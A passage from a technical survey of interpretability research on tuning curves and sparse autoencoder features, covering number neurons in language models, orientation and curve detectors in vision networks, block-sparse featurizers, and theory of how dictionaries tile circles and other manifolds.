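Splitting the data removes lucky choices, but it doesn't change which shapes the ranking favours. A unit with average activities of (0, 2, 4, 2, 0) at the values 1 to 5 has a linear correlation of 0 with the value, because the rise up to 3 cancels the fall after it. A unit with activities of (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) has a correlation of 1. A unit with an off-centre peak, such as (2, 4, 2, 0, 0), has a correlation of −0.76, which is still smaller in size than that of a clearly monotonic unit.

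When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by linear correlation, they found none with bell-shaped response curves near the top in any model. They then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve, which can rise and then fall, predicted held-out values. They fitted the curve on even or odd numbers and tested it on the others. A quadratic explains 92% of the variance in the symmetric example above, where a straight line explains none.

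They counted a neuron in the top 30 as bell-shaped if a quadratic explained at least 15 percentage points more of its variance than a line did and the fitted curve peaked between 5 and 36. The minimum gain is necessary because a quadratic always fits the same data at least as well as a line.

| Model family | Models | Bell-shaped share of top 30 | Correlation between digit and word curves |
|---|---|---|---|
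| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

The zero counts of bell-shaped neurons apply only to the top 30. Every model had hundreds to thousands of bell-shaped neurons among all its well-tuned ones. A researcher who ranked neurons by linear correlation would have concluded that these models represent number only with neurons whose activation steadily rises or falls as the number increases.

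The share of neurons that are bell-shaped is less certain than the existence of such neurons, and Wu and colleagues note that it depends on the cutoff. The rule can also classify a curve that never falls as bell-shaped. If a neuron's activity rises steadily from 1 to 10 and stays flat up to 40, a quadratic explains 37 percentage points more of its variance than a line and peaks at about 26, so the neuron counts as bell-shaped. If the activity follows a logarithmic curve, which also never falls, the quadratic gains 12 points, just below the cutoff. The share also depends on the range of numbers tested, since a neuron that peaks at 60 would appear to rise steadily from 1 to 40.

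A quadratic also assumes one broad hump, which doesn't fit many sparse autoencoder features well. If a feature is active only on the number 20, a quadratic over 1 to 40 explains about 3% of its variance, so the feature would rank near the bottom even though it is perfectly selective. The year features that activate once every ten years would also rank low.

Wu and colleagues had one prompt per number, so they tested each curve on numbers left out of the fit and needed a formula to predict its height there. With several sentences per number, a researcher can compute one tuning curve from half of each number's sentences and another from the other half, then rank features by how well the two curves agree. This works for curves with humps, plateaus or repeating peaks. Plotting the curves then requires a third set of sentences, because the ranking has used both halves.

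This problem also arises in neuroscience. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, expected each neuron's response to rise or fall steadily as the number of items grew, and tested this with linear regression. Of 57 neurons, 14 responded significantly more as the number grew and 17 responded significantly less. That test would miss a neuron whose response peaked symmetrically in the middle of the range.

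Later recordings in monkeys seemed to show neurons tuned to individual numbers from 1 to 5. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, showed that monotonic neurons could produce the same plots. For each of two brain areas, they simulated 50 neurons whose responses rose with number and 50 whose responses fell, and added noise. Without noise, every neuron would prefer either 1 or 5, but noise made some respond most to 2, 3 or 4. They then grouped the neurons by preferred number and averaged each group, which produced bell-shaped curves even though no neuron had been given a bell-shaped response. Averaging sparse autoencoder features by preferred value could mislead researchers in the same way. Plotting individual features on new sentences would reveal the error, because a peak that came from noise would not reappear.

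### Digits and words

To check whether neurons responded to quantity or only to digits, Wu and colleagues selected bell-shaped neurons using digits, then measured their curves again with the numbers written as words. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the two curves of each neuron had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70. For randomly chosen neurons in the same models, the correlations were 0.30 to 0.51.

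The random baseline is well above zero, perhaps because digits and words share some structure. For example, 27 and "twenty-seven" both have a separate part for the seven, and one-digit numbers are also single words. The margin above this baseline therefore matters more than the correlation itself. This margin was large in Phi but modest in Ministral, the smaller Mistral model. Wu and colleagues also report that 73 to 83% of the bell-shaped neurons in these three families had a correlation above 0.5, but the baseline range also reaches at least 0.5.

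One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B peaked near 18 in both formats, and its two curves had a correlation of 0.96. The model's average was 0.65, so this neuron is not typical. In most Qwen models the correlation was below 0.55, and in Qwen3-14B it was 0.01. The neurons with bell-shaped curves there seem to respond to how the number is written.

A researcher can test a sparse autoencoder feature the same way, by selecting it with one wording of the values and plotting its response to another. If the results agree, the feature isn't responding to one particular token, but it could still be responding to the last digit, which both wordings contain. For years and other multi-digit values, the researcher therefore also needs to compare responses to numbers that share a digit with responses to numbers that are close in size.

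### How width and spacing may grow with number

Even with sound selection, curves for large numbers may be wider than those for small ones. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* reports that tuning width increases with preferred number in human brain areas, with similar changes in cross-validated data. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes the same broadening in single neurons of humans, monkeys and birds. This broadening fits Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable difference between two quantities is proportional to their size. If a unit tuned to 10 stays above half its peak from 8 to 12, one tuned to 40 would do so from 32 to 48. The second range is four times as wide, but the top of each is 1.5 times the bottom.

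Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether language models space numbers in a similar way. The study placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences each, averaged the activation vectors for each number and measured the distance between every pair. It fitted these distances with

$$d(n_1, n_2) = a + b\,\lvert n_1^{\beta} - n_2^{\beta} \rvert$$

where β = 1 means that distance depends on the difference between two numbers, and β close to 0 means that it depends on their ratio. In models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, β was about 0.01, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. At the layers where the pattern was clearest in Llama, logarithmic spacing explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance and linear spacing 14 to 32%.

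One explanation is that training gives more room to common numbers. Wu and colleagues derive this for an idealised model that stores number as a position φ(*n*) on a line from 0 to 1 and reads it with a fixed amount of error. If number *n* occurs with frequency *p*(*n*), the positions that best separate frequent numbers satisfy

$$\phi'(n) \propto p(n)$$

In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that frequency fell as 1/*n*^0.77. The formula then gives a position φ that grows as *n*^0.23, which is less compressed than the measured β of 0.01. If frequency fell as 1/*n*, φ would grow as log *n*. In this simple model, frequency alone therefore doesn't account for spacing that close to logarithmic.

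Cacioli measured distances between whole activation vectors, not the tuning of single units. Units whose activations each rise with the logarithm of the number would produce logarithmic distances even if none had a bell-shaped curve. The method also can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves that flatten out. A planned test showed that larger numbers are represented less precisely in Llama, but didn't show this in Mistral or Qwen. It is reasonable to expect features to have wider curves at larger numbers, but these distances don't show that they do.

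If features do follow this spacing, a plot on an ordinary number axis can suggest uneven feature splitting. For example, ten features might peak at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, each with a width proportional to its peak. Seven peak below 100 and three above, so the dictionary seems to divide small numbers more finely. On a logarithmic axis, the same ten features are evenly spaced and equally wide. Gurnee and colleagues' character-count features also widen as the count grows, so comparisons of their width and coverage depend on the axis too.

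## Line and curve orientation in image networks

Researchers don't have to choose between a linear and a logarithmic axis for angles, because a ten-degree turn is the same size everywhere on a circle. Angles are also easy to control, since researchers can draw a line or curve at any angle without changing the rest of the image. They have used such drawings to test single neurons, sparse autoencoder features and blocks (groups of directions that activate together).

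### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of the image-recognition network InceptionV1. Each neuron responds most to curves at one angle, and its activity falls gradually as the curve turns away from that angle.

Photographs aren't labeled with the angle and radius of the curves in them, so the researchers drew artificial curves and varied both. The most effective curves raised a neuron's activity up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Tightly bent curves activated a neuron over a wider range of angles than gentle ones, because a tight bend contains more directions. In places, a barely visible change in angle or radius shifted the activity by several standard deviations, so a tuning curve measured in coarse steps may look smoother than it is.

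Artificial images can also hide what a neuron responds to in practice. One neuron in the next layer responded to upward-facing curves and, confusingly, to curves at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was detecting the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

Cammarata and colleagues compared the ten neurons using radial tuning curves, in which the direction from the centre is the angle of the stimulus and the distance from the centre is the neuron's activity. A neuron with one preferred angle appears as a single petal, which is never cut in two because the plot has no end points. The petals left two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons, called double-curve detectors, respond to curves at two very different angles and help fill these gaps.

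### Features that fill the gaps

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and tested the features on the same kind of artificial curves. Some features in mixed3b closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded most strongly to angles in the gaps between those neurons' preferred angles, so the network represented these angles through combinations of neurons.

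Gorton presents these features as examples, not a systematic survey, and plots only some of the new ones. The plots therefore show that features exist at the missing angles, but not how many cover each angle or whether some are redundant.

The heights in these plots can also be misleading. They are in standard deviations, so a sparse feature can look more responsive than a neuron simply because it is active less often. Suppose one unit has an activity of 1 on 10% of inputs, another has an activity of 1 on 1% of inputs, and both are at 0 on the rest. Their standard deviations are about 0.3 and 0.1, so an activity of 1 has a height of about 3 for the first unit and 10 for the second.

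Gorton also examined a double-curve neuron. Its two peaks could mean that the network treats the two curves as a single feature, or that two separate features share the neuron through superposition. Of the three autoencoder features that used this neuron most, two responded to one curve each and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activity of the double-curve feature fell and that of the single-curve features grew. An L1 penalty generally lowers activity, which could explain the fall but not the growth. The result favours superposition, although it comes from one neuron and three penalty settings.

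Some gaps may remain because Gorton trained the main autoencoder on only one of mixed3b's parallel branches, the one where curve neurons are concentrated. A dictionary trained on one branch can miss features that the full layer contains. Later autoencoders trained on the entire layer showed that many features are spread across branches, and even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weights on the branch Gorton first used.

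### Measuring orientation in vision transformers

A straight line looks the same after a 180-degree rotation, but a curve does not. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, found this difference in mixed3b by learning one dictionary from 16 rotations of each image and their mirror images. A line feature matched itself after half a turn, while the curve features needed a full turn. Tuning curves for lines therefore run from 0 to 180 degrees.

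In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) measured line orientation in vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a token. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features for each layer of each network they tested. The training data came from 256 photographs, which they rotated at random because ordinary photographs don't contain all orientations equally.

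They then tested the features on gratings, patterns of parallel stripes that fade towards the edges. The gratings had 36 orientations five degrees apart, four phases (sideways shifts of the stripes) and five spatial frequencies (numbers of stripes per image), which makes 720 images. Averaging a feature's activity over all patches gives one response *r*(θ, φ, *f*) for each orientation θ, phase φ and frequency *f*.

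Phase matters little if the question is which way the stripes run, so Mohan and colleagues combined the four phases by a root mean square:

$$\bar r(\theta, f) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} \sum_{\phi} r(\theta, \phi, f)^2}$$

Some units, such as neurons, can have negative responses, and squaring stops these from cancelling positive ones. For example, responses of 2, 0, −2 and 0 have an ordinary average of zero but a root mean square of 1.41. Feature responses are never negative, so squaring mainly gives higher values to features whose responses are uneven. A feature with responses of 4, 0, 0 and 0 has a root mean square of 2, while one with four responses of 1 has a root mean square of 1, although both have an ordinary average of 1.

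**The orientation selectivity index.** Each feature now has five curves, one per frequency. To score a curve, Mohan and colleagues subtract its lowest value, which leaves r̃(θ), and compute

$$\mathrm{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)\, e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)}$$

The formula turns each response into an arrow whose length is the response and whose direction is twice the orientation angle. Arrows for 0 and 180 degrees therefore point the same way, and arrows for perpendicular lines point in opposite directions. The index is the length of the arrows' vector sum divided by the sum of their individual lengths.

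With four orientations, 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, the arrows point right, up, left and down. For a curve of (4, 2, 0, 2), the up and down arrows cancel, leaving a length of 4 to the right. Dividing this by the total length of 8 gives an index of 0.5. The table compares this curve with four others.

| Response at 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° | After subtracting the minimum | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0, 2 | 4, 2, 0, 2 | 0.5 |
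| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 4, 0 | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 0 |
| 9, 7, 5, 7 | 4, 2, 0, 2 | 0.5 |
| 5.1, 5, 5, 5 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The curve with two perpendicular peaks scores zero, even though it is far from flat. The last curve is almost flat but gets a perfect score, because subtracting the minimum removes nearly all of it. The index therefore measures the shape of a curve's variation but not its size.

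For each feature, Mohan and colleagues kept whichever of the five frequencies had the highest index. This gives an untuned feature five chances to look selective. If each of five independent curves had a 5% chance of exceeding some cutoff, at least one would exceed it 23% of the time. To account for this, their shuffle test recomputes the index for all five curves after each shuffle of the orientation labels and keeps only the highest. A feature counts as selective if fewer than 5% of the shuffled results reach its real index.

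The orientation recruitment score is the share of features that pass the cutoff. Since the cutoff applies to each feature separately, about 5% of untuned features can pass by chance, or about 100 in a dictionary of 2,048 untuned features.

The test can also miss very narrow features. If a feature responds to only one of the 36 orientations, its index is 1 wherever the shuffle puts that response, so every shuffle ties with the real curve and the feature fails. A feature that responds to two neighbouring orientations also fails, because about 6% of shuffles put the two responses side by side again. But gratings five degrees apart look alike, so a weak response that drifts smoothly with orientation can pass easily, which makes an untrained network a useful second baseline.

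**Half-width.** For the selective features, Mohan and colleagues fitted a von Mises curve, which is a bell shape on a circle:

$$r(\theta) = b + A \exp\big(\kappa[\cos 2(\theta - \theta_{\text{pref}}) - 1]\big), \qquad \text{half-width} = \tfrac{1}{2}\arccos\Big(1 - \frac{\ln 2}{\kappa}\Big)$$

Here *b* is the floor of the curve, *A* is its height above the floor and κ sets how narrow it is. The half-width is the distance from the peak to the point where the curve has fallen halfway to its floor. It is about 25 degrees for κ = 2 and 11 degrees for κ = 10. Mohan and colleagues assign a half-width of 90 degrees to any fit with κ below ln 2, or 0.69. The half-width formula still has a solution for κ down to 0.35, so their rule would record half-widths between 45 and 90 degrees as 90. They say fits with κ below ln 2 are rare.

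### Depth, training method and choice of unit

Orientation-selective features were more common in early layers, but how deep they persisted differed between training methods. In deep layers, they were most common in MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. They disappeared earliest in AIMv2, which learns to predict an image piece by piece. DINOv3, which learns without labels by matching its own outputs, had more selective features than its predecessor DINOv2, and its features were more broadly tuned. Tuning half-widths were mostly 15 to 40 degrees, similar to those of neurons in the primary visual cortex.

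At those half-widths, a feature stays above half its peak for 30 to 80 degrees, so three to six evenly spaced features could cover all 180 degrees. A layer with many more selective features than that must have several that cover the same orientations. These features aren't necessarily redundant, because each one's curve is measured at the frequency it responds to most. One may respond most to wide vertical stripes and another to narrow ones.

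The comparison of training methods used one large network per method, but these networks also differ in their training data. Mohan and colleagues partly checked the effect of this difference using three networks that all learned to match images with captions, and concluded that training method matters most.

They also measured orientation without selecting individual units. Across all pairs of gratings, they correlated the distance between the network's activation vectors with the difference in orientation. A high correlation means that orientation organises the whole layer. The correlation stayed high until about 60% of the way through the DINO networks, had collapsed by 10% of the way through AIMv2, and was still rising at the last layer of MAE.

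A linear readout recovered the orientation with over 95% of the variance explained in every network and layer, including those where the correlation had declined. A low score on either measure therefore doesn't mean that the network has lost the orientation.

In the four-orientation example, two units with curves of (4, 2, 0, 2) and (2, 4, 2, 0) can together identify all four orientations, since each orientation gives a different pair of responses. Both units have an index of 0.5. Four features that each respond to a single orientation carry the same information, but each has an index of 1. The share of sharply tuned units therefore depends on how the researcher divides the layer into units or features, as well as on what the layer represents.

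*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) reports a difference of this kind in a transformer trained on recordings of neurons. It used moving gratings to test combinations of orientation and temporal frequency. The median sparse autoencoder feature responded to 40% of the conditions, compared with 90% for the baseline units. The paper takes this as evidence that the features are more interpretable, but training for sparsity pushes features to be inactive on most inputs, so they would probably respond to fewer conditions whatever the network represents.

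Mohan and colleagues switched from features to neurons to study how orientation tuning develops, because a neuron keeps its identity throughout training. In a large caption-matching network, training raised the share of selective neurons in early and middle layers compared with an untrained network, but lowered neurons' selectivity in deep layers. The results for neurons and features are not directly comparable, and both were measured with gratings, which look very different from most photographs.

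### One block for every angle

In InceptionV1, neurons and features both divide the circle of curve angles into ranges, with each neuron or feature responding to one range. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the network represents these angles as one connected shape, and that the separate ranges are an artifact of looking at one direction in activation space at a time. They propose block-sparse featurizers, which replace each single feature with a block of *b* decoder directions.

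In place of a feature's single non-negative activity, block *g* has *b* numbers, or coordinates, which can be negative. Its contribution to the reconstruction and its norm are

$$m_g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{b} z_{gj}(x)\, d_{gj}, \qquad \lVert z_g(x) \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{b} z_{gj}(x)^2}$$

where *d*ᵍʲ is the block's *j*th direction and *z*ᵍʲ(*x*) is its coordinate. The norm ‖*z*ᵍ‖ measures how active the block is. The version used for curves applies the TopK rule to these norms, so sparsity limits the number of active blocks but not the number of coordinates inside them.

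Suppose a block with two coordinates represents a curve of strength *s* at angle θ as (*s* cos θ, *s* sin θ). Its norm is *s* at every angle, so the norm's tuning curve is flat, and the coordinates determine the angle. A single feature's activity depends on both strength and angle. If a feature's direction points to 0 degrees and its activity is 3, the curve could have strength 3 at 0 degrees or about 3.46 at 30 degrees. The block distinguishes these cases as (3, 0) and (3, 1.73).

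Fel and colleagues trained blocks of 16 directions on InceptionV1 and tested them on artificial curves. Each neuron and each TopK feature responded to a narrow range of angles, but one block was active at every angle, and its contributions traced a closed loop.

They then split this loop into harmonics, components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on during a full turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The first harmonic distinguishes all angles, the second is the same for curves 180 degrees apart, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. Fel and colleagues use the second to explain why some curve neurons respond again when a curve is rotated by half a turn. Cammarata and colleagues had seen weak responses of this kind in the two layers they studied that come before mixed3b.

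Fel and colleagues ran a control to test whether the higher harmonics were noise. They kept only the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal size, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then held 0.04% each, far below the measured values.

The control rules out noise, but ordinary tuning curves could also produce these harmonics. A bell-shaped curve narrower than a cosine always contains higher harmonics. For example, a set of neurons with identical von Mises curves at different preferred angles and a half-width of about 30 degrees would have 57%, 30% and 10% of its variation in the first three harmonics, even though none of those neurons would respond again after half a turn. The higher harmonics therefore don't by themselves show that the network has learned separate symmetries.

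The neurons also complicate the claim that wedges are an artifact, because they are part of the network itself and divided the circle before anyone trained a dictionary. A later layer can combine the neurons into one smooth representation of angle or use them individually as detectors. We can't tell which it does from the fact that a block reconstructs the activations well.

### What changes with the unit

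A block keeps the values of a concept together without a separate step to find related features. In an artificial dataset made by adding up known shapes, individual blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape, while the best-matching TopK features recovered about 53%. The data followed the assumption behind the blocks, so the result shows what blocks can do when that assumption holds. Fel, Kowal and Byun note in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that ordinary features fragment the geometry more than they lose it, and that further analysis can regroup them.

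Blocks also reduce the number of bits needed to record which units are active. Choosing 8 of 4,096 blocks takes about 81 bits. If each block has four directions, an ordinary dictionary of the same size has 16,384 features, and choosing 32 of them takes about 330 bits. If the ordinary code uses only one feature per concept, choosing 8 of 16,384 takes about 97 bits, but the reconstruction is probably worse. Fel and colleagues counted the total bits for DINOv3, including those for the coordinates and the remaining error. For the type of block they used on curves, the total was lowest with two to four directions per block.

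A block's individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating its directions together with its coordinates leaves both the reconstruction and the norm unchanged. A tuning curve for one coordinate therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of rotation. Fel and colleagues instead apply principal component analysis to the block's contributions, which orders the directions by how much the contributions vary along them. The usual summary measures are also uninformative when a block's norm is the same at every angle. Such a block has no preferred value, and its coverage is 1 everywhere, however precisely its coordinates distinguish the angles.

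A block can also confuse two values with one. If curves at 0 and 90 degrees appear together and their contributions add, the two-coordinate block gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which is also its code for a single, stronger curve at 45 degrees. Two narrowly tuned features would both be active, which would distinguish the two curves from a single one. A larger block that includes the second harmonic can also distinguish them, because in that harmonic the contributions from 0 and 90 degrees cancel, while a single curve at 45 degrees gives a clear response.

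The researcher must also choose the block size. A circle needs only two directions, while a block of sixteen has enough to hold all ten known curve neurons separately. Finding one sixteen-direction block that covers every angle is therefore weaker evidence for a single circular representation than finding a two-direction block that does. Fel and colleagues also suspect that blocks in this form would suit language models poorly, because other structure, such as order in time, may matter more there.

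## Circles and other synthetic shapes with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain how InceptionV1 represents the angle of a curve, so it is hard to tell whether a dictionary that divides the angles into ranges is wrong. With synthetic data, researchers choose the shapes themselves, so they can compare a dictionary with the right answer. They can also see how much of the division comes from how they train the autoencoder.

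### Why narrower features lower the loss

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty to reconstruct points on a circle of radius one. In dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 features, each feature was active on one arc of the circle, and the arcs were shorter in the larger dictionaries. The total loss fell slightly as the arcs shrank, and it could keep falling until dozens of features covered the circle.

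A short calculation shows where this gain comes from. Suppose *n* decoder directions are evenly spaced around the circle, and the code reconstructs each point exactly from the two nearest ones. The average total activity per point, which the L1 penalty multiplies by λ, is then

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

With an ideal code, the penalty is 1.27 for 4 features, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. It can't fall below 1, because every point is at distance one from the centre and every decoder direction has length one. Going from 4 to 8 features cuts the penalty by 17%, and going from 8 to 24 cuts it by another 5%. A trained encoder only approximates this ideal code, but the calculation fits the small and shrinking gains on the circle.

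Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version for concepts whose values fill a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere. They start with one direction per dimension, all perpendicular to each other, which is enough to reconstruct every point. Their loss is half the squared error plus an L1 penalty, which shrinks each coefficient and leaves the reconstruction short by λ in every dimension. In a plane, the missing piece points diagonally and has length 1.41λ. If a new feature pointing the same way activates slightly, the reconstruction term falls at a rate of 1.41λ and the penalty rises at a rate of λ, so the total loss falls. As long as λ is not too large, adding any other direction in the plane also lowers the average loss, unless it matches an existing direction or its opposite.

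Exact copies are unstable for the same reason. If the dictionary holds the perpendicular directions plus duplicates of them, an arbitrarily small rotation of one duplicate lowers the loss. L1 training therefore pushes identical features apart when a concept has several dimensions. This doesn't happen when a concept has a single direction, because two copies that share the activity give the same loss as one.

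The proof doesn't cover TopK, which has no penalty to save. There the pressure comes from the limit on active features. If the limit leaves one active feature for a circle, every point has to lie close to a single decoder direction. Keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 32 features, and keeping it below 1% takes about 315. With two active features, a dictionary of four reconstructs the circle perfectly. For a concept with *d* dimensions and *k* active features, where *k* is less than *d*, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of features needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as

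$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

With eight dimensions and one active feature, a tenfold smaller error multiplies this lower bound by ten million.

Dalili and Mahdavi also varied how many features a TopK autoencoder could activate per input on synthetic activations. They counted how many features made up 90% of what the dictionary contributed to a concept's directions. For a 16-dimensional concept, the count was about 32 when 64 features could be active, and 647 when only 32 could. For a four-dimensional concept, it stayed near 8. The counts of about 32 and 8 are roughly twice the number of dimensions, as expected if each axis needs one feature for its positive side and one for its negative side.

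*C²R* (2026) analyses a case with two features and concludes that both L1 and TopK favour replacing two active features with one when reconstruction quality is equal. The replacement lowers the L1 total, and under TopK it leaves room for another feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a related explanation of feature splitting, in which an optimal dictionary favours features that switch off separately.

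### Dividing a dictionary between concepts

A dictionary for a real network has to represent many concepts, so every feature on a circle is one that can't represent something else. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem. They assume that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular directions, which lets them add up the losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

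Here *p*ᵢ is the share of inputs that contain concept *i*, *n*ᵢ is the number of features that represent it, *L*ᵢ is the remaining loss on that concept, and *N* is the size of the dictionary.

For a concept that is either present or absent, the first feature removes most of the loss and a second adds nothing. If all concepts were like this, the best dictionary would give one feature to each of the *N* most common ones. For a manifold, the loss can fall gradually as features accumulate. The model describes both frequency and loss with power laws:

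$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}$$

The exponent α sets how quickly concept frequency falls with rank. With α = 0.5, the 100th most common concept is 1,000 times rarer than the most common one. The exponent β sets how quickly extra features reduce the loss on one concept. With β = 0.2, doubling the features lowers that loss by 13%.

At the best allocation, moving a feature from one concept to another can't reduce the total loss, so the last feature on each concept must save the same amount. This gives

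$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is below α, the fraction in the exponent is greater than 1, and the most common concepts keep a fixed share of the dictionary however large it becomes. The number of concepts with at least one feature, *D*(*N*), then grows more slowly than the dictionary:

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8, so a dictionary 100 times as large finds only about 40 times as many concepts. In a very large dictionary, the most common concept would take about 22% of the features, and the ten most common together would take about half. If β is above α, the number of concepts grows in proportion to the dictionary's size.

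Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common concept is a manifold and all the others are either present or absent. With α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. Each present-or-absent concept takes one feature, so about 97 million features represented the one manifold. Balancing the savings as above gives the same figure when β is about 0.05.

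This outcome depends on the loss continuing to fall slowly. In the calculation for the circle, the excess penalty falls as the inverse square of the number of features (β = 2). A common circle would then take up many features but a shrinking share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. The same number of features lies further apart on a higher-dimensional sphere, so the loss falls more slowly. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 features, with no sign of a plateau.

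### Shapes that vary in strength

All points on these circles and spheres are equally far from the centre. In a network, a concept can also vary in strength, as Engels and colleagues had seen in real activations. When Michaud and colleagues drew points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two features per dimension, or four for a plane. JumpReLU autoencoders behaved the same way. Michaud and colleagues call this result probably the strongest argument against the idea that manifolds take up most of a dictionary.

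The encoder probably causes the limit. The proof by Dalili and Mahdavi assumes the best possible code for every input, and under that assumption extra directions would still help at each distance. But a ReLU encoder activates a feature when the input's projection onto one direction exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a feature is active within 26 degrees of its preferred angle at distance 1, within 63 degrees at distance 2, and nowhere at distance 0.5. The range is the same at every distance only if the threshold is zero, and each feature is then active over half the circle. This suits a dictionary of four broad features.

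TopK has no fixed threshold. If an encoder has no biases, doubling the strength of an input doubles every encoder output, so the same features stay in the top *k*. Variation in strength may therefore do less to stop TopK from dividing a shape finely. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU.

They could not determine whether β is below α in real dictionaries. For a first guess at α, they ranked the features of two autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, by firing frequency. Frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which the model doesn't allow. Feature splitting also changes how often features fire, so their frequencies may not match those of the concepts. A second guess, which they admit is speculative, uses how quickly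 language models improve with size and puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

Decoder directions provide more direct evidence. If 24 features divide a circle evenly, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Michaud and colleagues found few features with a neighbour that close in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined. In one dictionary, they checked the features whose nearest neighbour had a similarity above 0.97, and none of those neighbours fired once across more than 250 million tokens. Very close neighbours were more common in InceptionV1, but some may be duplicates. The character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also evidence of a real family that doesn't keep subdividing. These findings are evidence against very fine division of circles and lines, but weaker evidence against division of higher-dimensional shapes, where thousands of features can coexist without being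 nearly parallel.

### A benchmark of 48 shapes

Testing how an autoencoder separates several concepts that appear together takes more than a single circle, so Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each type has six variants, for a total of 48 instances.

A shape's intrinsic dimension is the number of values needed to specify a position on it, which is one for a circle. Its embedding dimension, *k*ᵢ for shape *i*, is the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains it, which is two for a circle, three for a sphere and four for the benchmark's version of the torus.

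Bhalla and colleagues centred each shape and scaled it to the same average size, so that large shapes would not dominate the loss. They then placed it at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. To make an activation vector, they chose four shapes at random, picked a point on each, and summed the points with a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features on two million such mixtures, setting the number of active features to nine different values from 3 to 25.

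The scaling makes the benchmark less varied than it looks. The six circles differ only in radius, so scaling makes them identical except for orientation. The same is true of the spheres, disks and segments, which leaves at most 28 distinct shapes.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

**Capture** requires a fixed group of at most *k*ᵢ features that reconstructs every point on the shape to within an error ε. Only the activities of these features change from point to point.

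**Shattering** means that different regions of the shape activate nearly separate sets of features. In the clearest case, each region has one active feature, and a different feature becomes active at the boundary. **Dilution** means that neighbouring regions activate overlapping sets, but no group of *k*ᵢ features accounts for the whole shape. Both are forms of tiling. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the benchmark, uses the terms the same way and places dilution between the other two.

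The subspace recovery theorem of Bhalla and colleagues gives conditions for capture. Suppose the dictionary contains *k* features whose directions span the *k*-dimensional space around a shape, and the absolute cosine similarity between any two features in the dictionary is below 1/(2*k* − 1). If the reconstruction error is small, an ideal method for choosing the code will put nearly all the activity into those *k* features.

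For a circle, the limit on the cosine is 1/3, so any two directions must be at least 71 degrees apart. A dictionary that divides the circle among eight features fails because neighbouring features are only 45 degrees apart. The theorem therefore applies only to dictionaries that don't tile the circle, and it doesn't establish whether training will produce one. Dalili and Mahdavi give a reason to expect that L1 training won't.

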